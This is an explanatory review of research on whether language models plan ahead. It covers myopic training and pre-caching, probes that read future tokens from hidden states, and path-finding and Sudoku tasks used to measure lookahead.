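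They think this could be useful for safety. If a model computes only what it needs to predict the next token, it may be easier to interpret and may be unable to do hidden work while writing filler. But the gap would have to stay small, or a myopic model would be too weak to be worth using.

### Does the gap grow with size?

Wu and colleagues tested eight models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, in Pythia, a family of open models that share a design and differ in size. They gave one copy of each model ordinary training and another myopic training, using the same 10 million sequences of 64 tokens. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap in loss between the two copies grew with model size. The larger models also showed wider gaps on standard language benchmarks. Wu and colleagues concluded that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

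The Pythia comparison is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 comparison because its models didn't start from scratch. Ten million short sequences are too few to train the larger models, so every run began from a checkpoint produced by ordinary training. The myopic runs started with weights shaped for preparation and had 640 million tokens in which to change them. A wider gap in larger models could mean that they depend more on pre-caching, or that they take longer to recover when training stops rewarding it. Myopic training also puts little pressure on a model to remove preparation that doesn't harm its current prediction, so some may have survived and made the gap too small.

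The training settings also changed with model size. The smallest model used a learning rate of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ and batches of 512 sequences, or about 19,500 updates. The largest used 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 64, or about 156,000 updates. Both models in each pair used the same settings, so the comparison within a pair is fair, but the trend across sizes mixes the effect of scale with that of eight times as many updates.

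The researchers also examined Pythia-410M's original training using its public checkpoints. Throughout training, the gradient from each position's own prediction was larger than the gradient from predictions at later positions. However, a smaller gradient can still have a large effect if it consistently points in the same direction.

Monea and colleagues avoided two of these problems by training from scratch on texts of 4,096 tokens. Separating state from prediction helped larger models more, but this increase came from the extra computation that separation adds. Compared with a control given the same extra computation, the separated models' advantage stayed at about 0.02 nats at all five sizes, so the conflict between preparation and prediction did not grow with model size. These experiments measure that conflict, but not how much later predictions gain from preparation. Larger models could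 therefore prepare more without more interference, particularly if they have capacity to spare.

### Tracing a feature to the loss that shaped it

A loss gap is a single number for a whole model, but Rofin and colleagues wanted to know which part of the training signal had built a particular feature. They divide the gradient into the direct, pre-cached and shared parts described earlier. They pick one hidden state and compute the gradient twice, the second time blocking any signal from passing back through that state. The part of the next token's gradient that disappears is direct, the part of later tokens' gradients that disappears is pre-cached, and whatever remains is shared.

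They then train a model to the end and fit a linear probe, whose direction w defines the feature. Next they repeat the entire run from the same starting weights with the data in the same order. If r is the hidden state at some moment in the second run and r\* is its final value, the distance still to go is

R = ½(w·r − w·r\*)².

At every update, they measure how much each part of the gradient reduces R, and they add up these reductions over training. A large total for the pre-cached part means that losses at later token positions pushed the feature towards its final form.

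They tested their ideas on two toy tasks, each with ten random tokens followed by ten predictable ones. In Majority, every predictable token is the most common token from the first half. In Conditioned Majority, it is the token that most often came straight after "A" in the first half. The second task requires something like an induction head, with one layer marking the tokens that follow an "A" and the next layer counting them. During the random half, neither the running count nor the mark helps predict the next token.

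Myopic models could still learn Majority, with at least 96% accuracy on the first predictable token. On Conditioned Majority they reached only 76%, compared with at least 99% for models trained normally. Rofin and colleagues also trained models with separate weights for the two halves, which prevents circuit sharing. Models with neither circuit sharing nor pre-caching had the weakest traces of the useless features, and restoring either one made the traces stronger.

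The Othello model shows the same division. Rofin and colleagues call a square useful if flipping its piece to the other colour would change which moves are legal. Probes read useful squares better than useless ones in every layer, and the gap is wider in deeper layers. The direct part explains the difference. Its 95% interval was 2.85 to 12.38 for useful squares and included zero for useless ones. A myopic version trained less stably and never matched the ordinary model, and probes recovered the board from it much less well. These results come from a single random seed, and the influence measurements cover only the 16 central squares.

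Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Averaged over ten seeds, ordinary models reached a loss of 2.53 and myopic ones 3.29. Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching. The gap of 0.76 is more than six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, but the two groups used different versions of myopic training. In Wu and colleagues' version, the weights that turn an earlier hidden state into keys and values still learn from the current prediction. Rofin and colleagues block the training signal before it reaches those weights, so the weights learn only from a position attending to itself. This removes the reward for preparation, but also much of the training that determines what attention retrieves. The reduced attention training probably accounts for some of the 0.76 gap.

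Probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles did about as well on myopic models as on ordinary ones, and the next-token loss contributed most to building those features. The exception was a feature for how far into the original story a passage came. In the middle layers, losses on later tokens contributed more to this feature than the next-token loss did. Pre-caching therefore seems unnecessary for simple syntax but appears to help models represent a passage's position in a story.

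### Features that serve later tokens in Gemma 2

Repeating a training run is too expensive for a large model, so for Gemma 2 2B Rofin and colleagues used the ratio described earlier, which is high when deleting a feature mostly affects later predictions. They switched off each of 16,384 features from the middle of the network at the token where it was most active. They measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much a probability distribution has changed. If dⱼ is the change in the prediction of token j, a feature active at position i has the ratio

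Q = (dᵢ₊₂ + dᵢ₊₃ + …) / dᵢ₊₁.

After the researchers dropped features with little effect on anything, 14,565 remained. Their ratios ranged from 0.002, for a feature for web code that refers to scripts and stylesheets, to about 13,700, for a feature for class and method definitions in code. Features for code, mathematics and text structure were over-represented at both extremes. When the researchers strengthened high-Q features, the model wrote more code and punctuation.

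This makes sense for programs, where an opening bracket or class definition constrains text well beyond the next token. It also fits the multiplication results, since both suggest that formal material needs more preparation than prose.

The evidence for breadcrumbs in Gemma comes from comparing Q with linear maps that predict later tokens, similar to those in the 2023 *Future Lens* study. Rofin and colleagues measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the directions a map uses to make its predictions. Alignment correlated negatively with Q at every distance, so the features that mostly serve later predictions were not the main source of lookahead.

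### Preparation without foresight

This is compatible with the Pythia results, in which pre-caching becomes more important as models grow, because a feature can be vital to later passes and still reveal very little about what the model will write. The two experiments measure different things. The myopia gap is how much a model's loss rises when training stops rewarding preparation, while the Gemma correlation concerns which features a linear map uses to guess nearby tokens.

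An induction head, for example, uses a record of each position's previous token. A record at "Okafor" that the previous token was "Ms" is useful if "Ms" appears again 300 tokens later, but it barely helps predict the next five words. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, found such records in models with separate streams for state and prediction. Some attention heads in the state stream recorded each position's previous token, and heads in the prediction stream searched those records for a match. Removing the recording heads hurt retrieval more than other predictions. The state stream kept the previous token through its last layer, while the prediction stream dropped it in later layers as it worked out the next token. Much of what a model prepares may therefore be information about earlier tokens.

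Information about future tokens can be decodable from a model's hidden states even without pre-caching. A linear map will pick up many breadcrumbs, such as the topic of food in the couplet, because these features are useful at almost every position in the text.

The Gemma method also has limits. Q compares only the direct and pre-cached parts, so it can't detect features that arose mainly from shared weights, and shared weights were probably the larger influence on useless squares in Othello. Q also describes the finished model, not how training produced it. The test passages ended about ten tokens after the feature, so they leave out preparation for anything more distant. Finally, although the correlation across 14,565 features is negative, a few dozen features could still be both pre-cached and predictive, and planning a rhyme may require no more than that.

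The results are therefore compatible. Gemma 2 2B is close in size to the largest Pythia model, and a model of that size could rely noticeably on pre-caching while most of its decodable lookahead still came from breadcrumbs. The results would conflict only if they showed that decodable lookahead improves with scale because pre-caching does, and none of these experiments supports that claim. Testing it would require repeating the Gemma analysis on models of several sizes, ideally ones with known training runs.

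### From training runs to a deployed model

Researchers can't measure a myopia gap from a finished model alone. Estimating it for Claude 3.5 Haiku would mean training a myopic version on the same data, and tracing the model's features by Rofin and colleagues' full method would mean repeating the original training run. Only Anthropic could do either, at great cost. The published gaps don't carry over either. They come from models of up to 2.8 billion parameters trained to predict the next token, and are little guide to models that later had reinforcement learning or that learned to predict several tokens at once.

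The local myopia bonus comes closer to showing whether a particular model plans ahead, because it is defined for one set of weights. Someone with access to those weights could estimate it as Wu and colleagues did for GPT-2. But a bonus of zero would not rule out planning that uses spare capacity or that also helps predict the next token.

Averaging the loss over ordinary text can also hide rare abilities. Suppose planning a rhyme matters for one token in 10,000, and the loss on that token would rise by 3 nats without it. If a model lost the ability to plan a couplet, its average loss would rise by only 0.0003 nats, which is 400 times smaller than the gap in GPT-2.

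## Reading future text from hidden states

Anyone with a trained model's weights can record its hidden states and try to predict from them what the model will write, without retraining the model. Researchers have tried to predict exact words, the subject of the next paragraph and properties of a whole answer. In ordinary text, exact words can be predicted at most about eight tokens ahead, while subject matter can be predicted much further ahead.

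### Decoding one later token

GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer open model from 2021, continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to produce the next token, "New". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether the same state also contains "York", the token after "New".

The simplest tool is a linear probe, with a learned matrix W and vector b. From a hidden state h, it computes:

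probabilities for the token k places ahead = softmax(Wₖh + bₖ)

Pal and colleagues trained a separate linear model for each layer and each distance, up to the fourth token ahead. In a second version, the linear model predicted the final-layer hidden state from which GPT-J would produce the future token, and GPT-J's output matrix converted that predicted state into probabilities. The two versions did about equally well.

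They also transplanted the hidden state into a different run. They gave GPT-J an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and replaced the hidden state at one layer of its last position with the one saved from "in". The layers above then process the saved state, and later positions can attend to the results. If the run continues with "New York", those words probably came from the saved state, since nothing in the new prompt suggests them.

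A hand-written prompt may work poorly for this, so they also trained a separate prompt for each layer, made of ten vectors instead of words. The model itself stays frozen while training adjusts these vectors until the predictions after the transplant match those of the original run.

The researchers tested all four methods on 1,000 positions from the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-J. The learned prompt recovered the second token ahead more than 48% of the time and worked best on hidden states from layer 14, halfway up the network. A baseline that used only counts of adjacent tokens scored 20.1%. The paper breaks down the layer-14 results by token length, and a weighted average of those results is about 25% for either linear model and about 20% for the hand-written prompts.

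However, the linear models had a harder task than the learned prompt, because GPT-J also receives the tokens in between in the transplanted runs. For example, it has "New" as input when it predicts "York". The adjacent-token baseline is therefore the better comparison, and the hidden state still adds about 28 percentage points to it.

The extra input also helps explain why accuracy fell so slowly with distance. By the fourth token, the run has already received the first three. For names several tokens long, accuracy with the learned prompt was 44%, 42% and 37% at the second, third and fourth tokens ahead, about the same as for other text or slightly lower.

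The test also favoured predictable text, because Pal and colleagues kept only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy on the second token rose from 26% where the model's confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. The main reported accuracy of 48% therefore applies to fairly easy positions, and the text in between accounts for some of it.

### How quickly exact words fade

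Ma and Rui ran a stricter test in 2026, as a control for their work on couplets. They had three open models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, always choosing the most probable token. For each layer and distance, they trained a linear probe to predict the token that far ahead from one hidden state, without the text in between. They counted a prediction as correct if the actual token was among the probe's top five. The baseline used only how often each token occurred in the models' output.

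Accuracy fell with every increase in distance. By the eighth token ahead, it was no better than the word-frequency baseline at any layer of any of the three models. Each measurement covered about 21,000 tokens, so noise is unlikely to explain the result.

This is a limit on what a simple probe can read, and the hidden states may contain more. A probe trained on 1,000 passages has seen few examples of most words, and a linear probe can't read information stored in a more complicated form. Another limitation, which Nainani and colleagues point out, is that the researcher fixes the distance in advance. A probe for the eighth token ahead could miss a word that the model will write at the end of the sentence, wherever that falls. Rhyme is an exception to the eight-token limit, since probes on couplets did far better at a similar distance.

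Written reasoning shows a similar decline. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* found that top-five accuracy dropped over the next eight tokens, especially on MMLU and GPQA, two question sets that depend heavily on knowledge. Accuracy held up longer on puzzles such as Parity and Cycle, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern.

A probe can predict text that follows a regular pattern even if the model isn't planning. In Hanna and Ameisen's example, a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, and the probe only has to learn to add a fixed amount to the current number. The longer horizon on Parity and Cycle may also come from regular patterns in the text, so it is weak evidence that models plan further ahead on those puzzles.

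*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested probes on a model with 0.3 billion parameters, trained on an artificial grammar with 32 tokens. It used a separate probe for each distance, and each had two layers so that it could learn more than a linear map. The results were still inconclusive about long-range structure, and the paper relied instead on a statistical measure of the dependence between compressed summaries of earlier and later states.

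### A horizon that changes during generation

How much a hidden state reveals may also depend on how much the model has already written. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to guess the heights of random people in the UK, one after another. Each model wrote 69 sequences of 60 guesses, with each sequence starting from a different height. The researchers used regression to predict later guesses from a hidden state and measured R², the share of the variation in those guesses that the regression accounts for.

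R² fell steeply as the target moved further away. At a fixed distance of eight tokens, which corresponds to the third upcoming guess, R² rose as the models wrote more, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1.0 for Qwen.

Yan and colleagues explain this with a Bayesian model. A prompt written by a person differs from text the language model would produce, so at first its predictions about how the text continues are uncertain and depend more on its general expectations. As it generates more text, the uncertainty shrinks and the plan stops shifting. On this account, early hidden states predict later text poorly because the plan changes in the meantime.

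Repetition is a simpler explanation for the rise. Both models always chose the most probable token, which often makes language models repeat themselves. If a sequence had settled into a loop, the guess three steps ahead would be as easy to predict as the next even number. The researchers asked for independent guesses to avoid this, but the models may not have complied. Each of these regressions also had only 69 examples and several thousand inputs, so some of the fit may be overfitting.

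Their second experiment tested another prediction of the Bayesian model, that the first few outputs should be more biased than later ones. The models had to continue a list of 64 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. With a true mean of 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, but it averaged 9.4 when the 64 examples were Llama's own earlier output, as predicted. The prediction also held at means of 50 and 0. At 30 and −30, however, Llama's own examples made its first number less accurate. For Qwen, the source of the examples made no significant difference at any of the seven means.

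The decline with distance agrees with the other studies. The rise during generation appeared on number lists, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that free text may behave differently.

### Several tokens from one pass

Engineers want to read ahead because a model that produces two usable tokens per pass needs fewer passes. Usually, the model guesses several tokens, checks them in its next pass, and keeps only those it would have written anyway, so the output stays the same. The number of tokens kept per pass measures how accurate the guesses were.

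Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025), in *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference*, worked out how well an ordinary model can predict the second token ahead if computing time doesn't matter. The model considers every likely next token y, predicts what would follow it, and averages the predictions:

p(second token | text) = Σ p(y | text) · p(second token | text, y), taken over all y

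This takes another computation for each candidate y, so the answer is not available in the first pass. For comparison, they froze a model and trained an extra output layer to predict the second token from its hidden states. They used Pythia models, and the task was translating German to English. The table shows how often the correct second token was among the top five predictions.

| Model size | Averaging over next tokens | Extra layer on frozen hidden states |
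|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 68% | 50% |
| 1 billion | 73% | 59% |
| 1.4 billion | 76% | 57% |
| 2.8 billion | 78% | 61% |

Some of the difference comes from light fine-tuning on translation, which only the averaging models received. But most of it probably comes from work the model does only once it has the next token. Training the rest of the network as well raised the largest model to 67% at best. Mehra and colleagues suggest that hidden states specialise in the next token too early. In large models, intermediate layers already give predictions close to the final one, so information about later tokens may be lost by the final layers. Similarly, in GPT-J the next token was easiest to read from the last layer, and later tokens were easiest to read from the middle layers.

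Predicting each position well doesn't guarantee a sensible phrase. *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the example "The zookeeper fed the", where the next word is equally likely to be "panda" or "lion" and the one after it "bamboo" or "meat". A model that chooses both words at once, instead of fixing one and choosing the other to match, will pair "panda" with "meat" or "lion" with "bamboo" half the time.

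Goel, Gagrani and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing*, predicted later tokens from frozen models without training anything. After the text, they added a column whose input was the average of the prompt's token vectors. They used the model's output at that column to predict the second token ahead. With one added column and 29 guesses, Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters produced 1.65 and 1.73 tokens per pass, so the right token was among the guesses about 65% and 73% of the time.

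Using three columns to reach further ahead lowered the figures to 1.51 and 1.57. The drop is consistent with a short horizon, but Goel and colleagues held total computation fixed, so each column had fewer guesses.

Fine-tuning considerably extends how far ahead a model can predict. In *Your LLM Knows the Future*, Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025) added placeholder tokens to the question "what is two plus two?" and found each token of the coming answer among an untuned model's top 200 predictions. After they trained the model on such placeholders, the correct tokens were in the top ten. An 8-billion-parameter model they tuned to predict eight extra tokens wrote code and mathematics nearly five times faster, and general chat about two and a half times faster.

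These speedups are weaker evidence of foresight than the paper's title suggests. The placeholders and extra columns pass through every layer and can attend to the whole text, so the model does new computation at those positions, whereas a probe reads only what the model has already computed at one position. Samragh and colleagues also added new weights for multi-token prediction. Their results show that much of what models write is predictable several tokens ahead, but not that the original model had already predicted it.

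### Why the gist lasts longer than the wording

The subject of upcoming text can be easier to predict than its exact wording, which depends on choices the model has yet to make. Suppose each of the next eight tokens has two equally likely options and every resulting sentence is about pandas. There are 256 possible sentences, so the best guess at the exact wording is right once in 256 times, while a guess that the subject is pandas is always right. Even if the model always picks the most probable token, which removes chance, working out the eighth token may require the seven passes before it.

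The subject is also a typical breadcrumb. This fits the finding from Gemma 2 that most of the features that let future text be decoded were not the ones that help the model predict later tokens.

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the next paragraph can be read from the hidden states at a paragraph break. They had Llama-3.2-3B write up to a million texts, totalling about ten million paragraphs, and tried two methods. The first, which needs no training, transplants the hidden states at the break, from all layers, into a run that contains only a paragraph break, and lets the model continue writing. The second uses a linear map to predict, from the hidden states, a vector that summarises the next paragraph. A separate model, SONAR, then turns that vector into text.

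They compared the results with the paragraph Llama had written. They measured the similarity between the two texts' embeddings, vectors that represent their meaning, and had GPT-4o-mini grade how closely the subject and details matched. The last row of the table shows what Llama wrote when it received the whole preceding text again.

| Source of the paragraph | Similarity | Related subject or closer | Shared details with supporting facts |
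|---|---|---|---|
| Transplanted hidden states | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Whole preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

With no context, the model scored 0.20 on similarity and matched the subject 4% of the time. Given only the paragraph's first five tokens, it scored 0.50 on similarity and 17% on details. The linear map thus recovered the subject well but almost none of the details. Transplanting recovered details more often but missed the subject more than half the time.

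Pochinkov and colleagues describe this as a lookahead of about five to ten tokens, meaning that the hidden states are about as informative as seeing the paragraph's opening words, which may reveal the subject of a hundred more. The figure doesn't mean that each of those five to ten tokens can be read from the hidden states, or that nothing beyond them can.

A bigger problem is that the prompts gave each text a title and a list of topics. The next paragraph often has the same subject as the whole text, and the model can represent that subject without looking ahead. A second experiment, on Gemma-2-9B, addresses much of this problem by using 20 texts that change topic at a paragraph break, for example from blockchain to Mayan architecture. When the researchers transplanted hidden states from just before the break, the output's average similarity to the second topic was 0.12. It rose to 0.48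 for states at the break and 0.65 for states just after it. The state at the break therefore carries information about the coming paragraph, not only about the text as a whole.

They conclude that the model does not plan very far ahead and forms its plan for a paragraph when it gets there. That may be right, but transplanting a hidden state is not a good way to find a plan for later text. A state from the middle of a paragraph about blockchain will lead the new run to continue that paragraph, whether or not the state also contains information about the Maya.

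Results for whole documents were weaker. The researchers trained another linear map from the hidden states at the end of the prompt to an outline of the entire response. The decoded outline matched the subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but shared even minimal details with the real outline in only 24%. Since the prompt states the subject, these results give little evidence that a model of this size plans a document's structure.

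### Properties of a whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, make a broader claim. They argue that as soon as a model has read a prompt, its hidden states encode properties of the whole response. They tested six:

- the length of the response in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- which animal will appear in the next sentence of a story
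- which option the model will choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question will be correct
- whether it will judge a factual statement correctly

The main experiments used four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base versions. The probes were small networks with one hidden layer, and the researchers chose the best model layer and probe size for each task. They removed responses that gave the answer away at the start, such as stories with an animal in the first two words. They balanced the classes in the four classification tasks, so chance accuracy was 25% for the animal, 20% for the multiple-choice answer and 50% for the other two.

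The probes beat chance on all four, and predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones in the chat models. Base models gave weaker results, particularly for length and steps. Probes trained on one dataset still worked on another, though less accurately, for instance when trained on school maths problems and tested on competition problems. Within each model family, results improved with model size, up to 72 billion parameters.

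Dong and colleagues also tracked two of the properties, the animal and the correctness of an answer, through the response. Prediction accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model starts with an overall plan and then mainly processes local wording, and that the outcome becomes clearer towards the end as text accumulates.

When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the base models gave estimates that had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most chat models did only slightly better. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that hidden states contain more about the response than models can report. But each probe was trained on many examples of the model's actual response lengths, and the models had no such training, so the comparison is weak evidence about what a model can access.

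The main difficulty is that the prompt may already imply the property of the response that the probe predicts. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer answer than a request for a date. A hard maths problem needs more steps than an easy one, and an obscure medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer. A probe could learn these relations from a hidden state that describes only the question, even if it predicts better than chance. A better comparison would be a probe of the same kind trained on another model's representation of the prompt. If it predicted the response equally well, the information would be about the prompt rather than a plan.

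The animal task is less open to this objection, because the first sentence of a story often has nothing to do with animals. Hanna and Ameisen therefore repeated it, using only the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. On Llama-3-8B, one of the models from the original study, their probes reached F1 scores (1 is perfect) of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer. Scores were about 0.6 on the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-3 and less than 0.5 on its other sizes. So the original result replicated on at least some models.

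They then tested whether the models use this information. They paired prompts that led to different animals and copied the hidden states at the last token of one prompt into the other, at every layer. If those states determined the animal, the second story should now contain the first story's animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model tested. In most cases the animal didn't change.

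Hanna and Ameisen add that the stories show little sign of leading up to a particular animal. In one, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but many other animals could be small and curious.

Dong and colleagues' paper predates this criticism and doesn't answer it, but it leaves open whether these representations influence the response. In their defense, the copying replaced the states at only one position, and later passes could still attend to the rest of the original prompt. If the information that determines the animal is spread over several tokens, changing one might not be enough, and Hanna and Ameisen themselves note that several features may be involved. The intervention also worked better on Llama-3-8B than on the Qwen models. The result is still strong evidence against the simplest interpretation of the probe, that the model has chosen its animal by the end of the prompt and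 stored the choice there.

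## Tasks in which lookahead is counted in steps

In the animal stories, it was unclear how much, if anything, the model had to work out before its first word. Puzzles remove that uncertainty. A researcher can build one in which the first move is right only if it leads to a goal several moves away, then increase the distance until the model fails. If guessing can't explain the model's success on the first move, the researcher can conclude without a probe that the model looked that far ahead. The drawback is that these puzzles look very little like ordinary text.

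### One hard choice and several easy ones

The puzzle on which Bachmann and Nagarajan showed that next-token training can fail is called the path-star task. Xu and colleagues later adapted it to count decision steps. Several equal paths run outwards from one starting point, and in the original version the model has to write out the whole path to a goal at the far end of one of them. Here is a small example with three paths:

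- 7 → 12 → 4 → 31
- 7 → 25 → 18 → 9
- 7 → 40 → 3 → 16

The model sees the links in random order:

4 31 | 7 25 | 3 16 | 18 9 | 7 40 | 12 4 | 25 18 | 7 12 | 40 3

If the start is 7 and the goal is 9, the correct answer is 7, 25, 18, 9.

The hard part of writing the path from 7 to 9 is choosing the first stop, 25, because three links leave 7 and nothing about them shows which one leads to 9. Working backwards from 9 takes the least computation. The link that ends at 9 begins at 18, the link that ends at 18 begins at 25, and the link that ends at 25 begins at 7. The model could also follow all three paths forwards and check which one reaches 9. Either way, it has to trace the whole path before it can write the first stop.

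The rest of the answer is easy because, in training, the model is given the correct "7, 25" when it predicts 18, so it only has to find the link that begins with 25 and copy the other end. An induction head can do this without using the goal. Once the model has learned this shortcut, only the loss on 25 trains it to work backwards.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models: a small transformer that started from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is a recurrent network. Each model trained on up to 200,000 graphs of a single shape, with the points numbered at random. The models learned the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is a third of the time in the example above. Training the less compute-intensive models for as many as 500 passes through the data didn't help.

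To check that the models had learned the shortcut, the researchers gave them a random first stop, such as 40, and let them continue. The models nearly always followed that path to the end, even when it led away from the goal. The exceptions were graphs with many paths, on which the models were hard to train.

### Taking the shortcut away

Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the answer in the model's input with a row of identical blank tokens, so the model had to predict every stop from the graph alone. Most models couldn't learn even the training graphs, but on some of the easier shapes, models learned the task and solved new graphs too. When GPT-2 Large learned a graph with five paths, its accuracy rose first on the later stops, as you would expect if it was learning to work back from the goal.

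These successes are real lookahead because the column that predicts 25 can't attend to the later columns that predict 18 and 9. It has to compute the path using only its own layers and what the columns for the graph have already computed.

In another version, the models had to write the path in reverse, as 9, 18, 25, 7. Even models trained from scratch could now learn the task, because each stop is one lookup away from the previous one. The researchers conclude that the models can learn the right-to-left solution. But a model that writes the path in reverse gets a new forward pass for every lookup, so this version only shows that the individual lookups are easy to learn.

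Removing the shortcut isn't always enough. Xu and colleagues trained models to predict only the first stop, leaving no later tokens where a shortcut could apply. A small transformer trained from scratch learned to solve three-step paths, like the one above, but failed completely at four steps. They present the success at three steps as a correction to Bachmann and Nagarajan, who had reported complete failure but hadn't tested such short paths. The two results are consistent, since the shortcut leaves a model with only the first stop to learn from, and Xu and colleagues show how long a path it can learn to solve from that stop alone.

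### Predicting several tokens at once

If the trouble is that the first stop gives too little feedback, training could supply more. In multi-token prediction, a model has K output layers on top of a shared network, and each predicts a token at a different distance. The loss adds up their errors:

−Σᵢ Σₖ log pₖ(xᵢ₊ₖ | x₁, …, xᵢ), with k running from 1 to K

Suppose K is 3 and the model has just read the starting 7. The third output layer has to predict 9, which it can copy from the statement of the goal. The second has to predict 18, which takes one lookup from 9. The first has to predict 25, which takes a second lookup, from 18. Training now gives some reward to a model that can do only part of the chain, and the model can learn the rest from there.

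Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, prove that a simplified two-layer transformer learns to attend first to the end of the path and then trace the stops backwards. In their experiments, multi-token prediction consistently beat next-token prediction on path-finding, the number game Countdown and logic problems.

Adding output layers that predict future tokens doesn't always enable a model to solve these tasks. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) tested star graphs with three or five paths of length three or five. Models with four such layers failed on the largest graphs. The only model that solved every test graph had learned to predict the order in which upcoming tokens would appear, which is easier than predicting the exact token at each distance.

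Another alternative is to train the model to predict its own next hidden state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that models trained this way solved close to 100% of path-star graphs of every shape tested. It also reports that multi-token prediction and two related methods made next-token prediction significantly worse on TinyStories, so training a model to predict further ahead can hurt its performance on ordinary text, even when that text is very simple.

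### What the prompt's hidden states share with later moves

The path-star results show only whether a model succeeds. *Internal Planning in Language Models* examines the internals of models that mostly succeed, to determine how strongly their processing of the prompt is related to each later token.

The researchers collected the hidden states for the whole prompt, from every layer except the last. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, to turn this large collection into a single code from a fixed list. A second autoencoder did the same for the final-layer hidden state that determines each later token. They then counted how often each prompt code A occurred with each later code B, and calculated the mutual information:

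I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))], taken over all pairs of codes

The information shared by the codes is zero if they are independent, and it rises the more one reveals about the other. The researchers divided each value by the largest in the same experiment, so the results show how the shared information changes with distance, but not its absolute amount.

The researchers trained models of the same design as GPT-3 Small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2020 model. On text from an artificial grammar, the prompt's hidden states shared the most information with the first new token, and the amount fell to about a fifth of that by ten tokens later. It did not decline this way on path-finding, where the model had to connect a fixed start to a fixed goal. With two stops in between, the hidden states shared more information with the second stop than with the first. With four stops,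 the shared information stayed fairly high throughout. The researchers think the models may be working backwards from the goal.

That is possible, but a model that improvised could produce a similar curve. On a path-finding problem, every stop depends on the links in the prompt, no matter how late the model works it out. A model using the copying shortcut would still write 18 because the prompt contains the link from 25 to 18. In the grammar, later tokens depend more on what the model has written since the prompt. The tasks may therefore account for some of the difference in horizon. The researchers say mutual information isn't a direct measure of planning, and they use it only for comparisons.

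The paper also compares next-token and multi-token training. On the longer paths, multi-token prediction raised accuracy from 60% to 85%, and the shared information was spread slightly more evenly over the stops. On the shorter paths, accuracy was 92% with next-token prediction and 88% with multi-token prediction, a difference within the variation between runs. On the grammar, the curves were nearly the same. The paper concludes that the two kinds of training did not differ consistently. That conclusion is fair for the horizon, but the accuracy gain on longer paths is far too large to be noise. The gain fits the idea that extra targets help most when the first stop is hardest to learn.

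Each of these graphs had two correct paths, so the researchers could study the one the model didn't take. Using only problems the model had solved, they measured how much information the prompt's hidden states shared with the unused correct path, and divided that by the amount shared with an incorrect decoy path. The decoy had no points in common with either correct path.

| Training | Shorter paths | Longer paths |
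|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 7.60 | 1.45 |
| Multi-token | 6.29 | 1.82 |

All four ratios are above one, so the hidden states contain more information about the unused solution than about the decoy. A model would produce this result if it compared both solutions before choosing, or if it marked every point connected to the goal and then took whichever path came out strongest, without comparing them. The researchers didn't alter the hidden states, so the ratios can't show whether the information about the unused solution affects the answer.

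### Extra passes before a move

Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, trained models to look ahead before committing to a token, a method they call latent lookahead. At a chosen position, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input, without converting it into a token, and repeats this a set number of times. They train the first of these hidden states to predict the next token, the second to predict the token after that, and so on. Each state can attend to all the others, including later ones, so information about a later token can change the first prediction. The model writes its next token after these steps are complete.

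Sudoku shows why lookahead could help. In a four-by-four puzzle, the row and column of the first blank may allow either 1 or 3. If a later blank in the same row can only be 3, the first one must be 1. A model that fills in the blanks in order has to work out the later one before it writes the first.

A two-layer transformer was trained on each of four tasks. In one of them, ProsQA, the model must determine which of two points in a network can be reached from a given start. A comparison model received the same number of extra tokens, but they were blank "pause" tokens, which gave it room to compute without any lookahead targets.

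| Task | Next-token training | With pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The difference of three percentage points on mazes is too small to mean much, since it amounts to six of the 200 mazes in the test set. The Sudoku gains are much larger than chance would explain.

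The extra passes give the model more computation, so Noci and colleagues also tried making the ordinary network deeper. On the small Sudokus, going from two layers to 32 raised its accuracy only from 78% to 80%. A two-layer model with 15 lookahead passes, which takes about as much computation as a 30-layer network, reached 89%. A version with the same extra passes but no targets for the intermediate states beat ordinary training but not the full method, so both the computation and the targets contributed.

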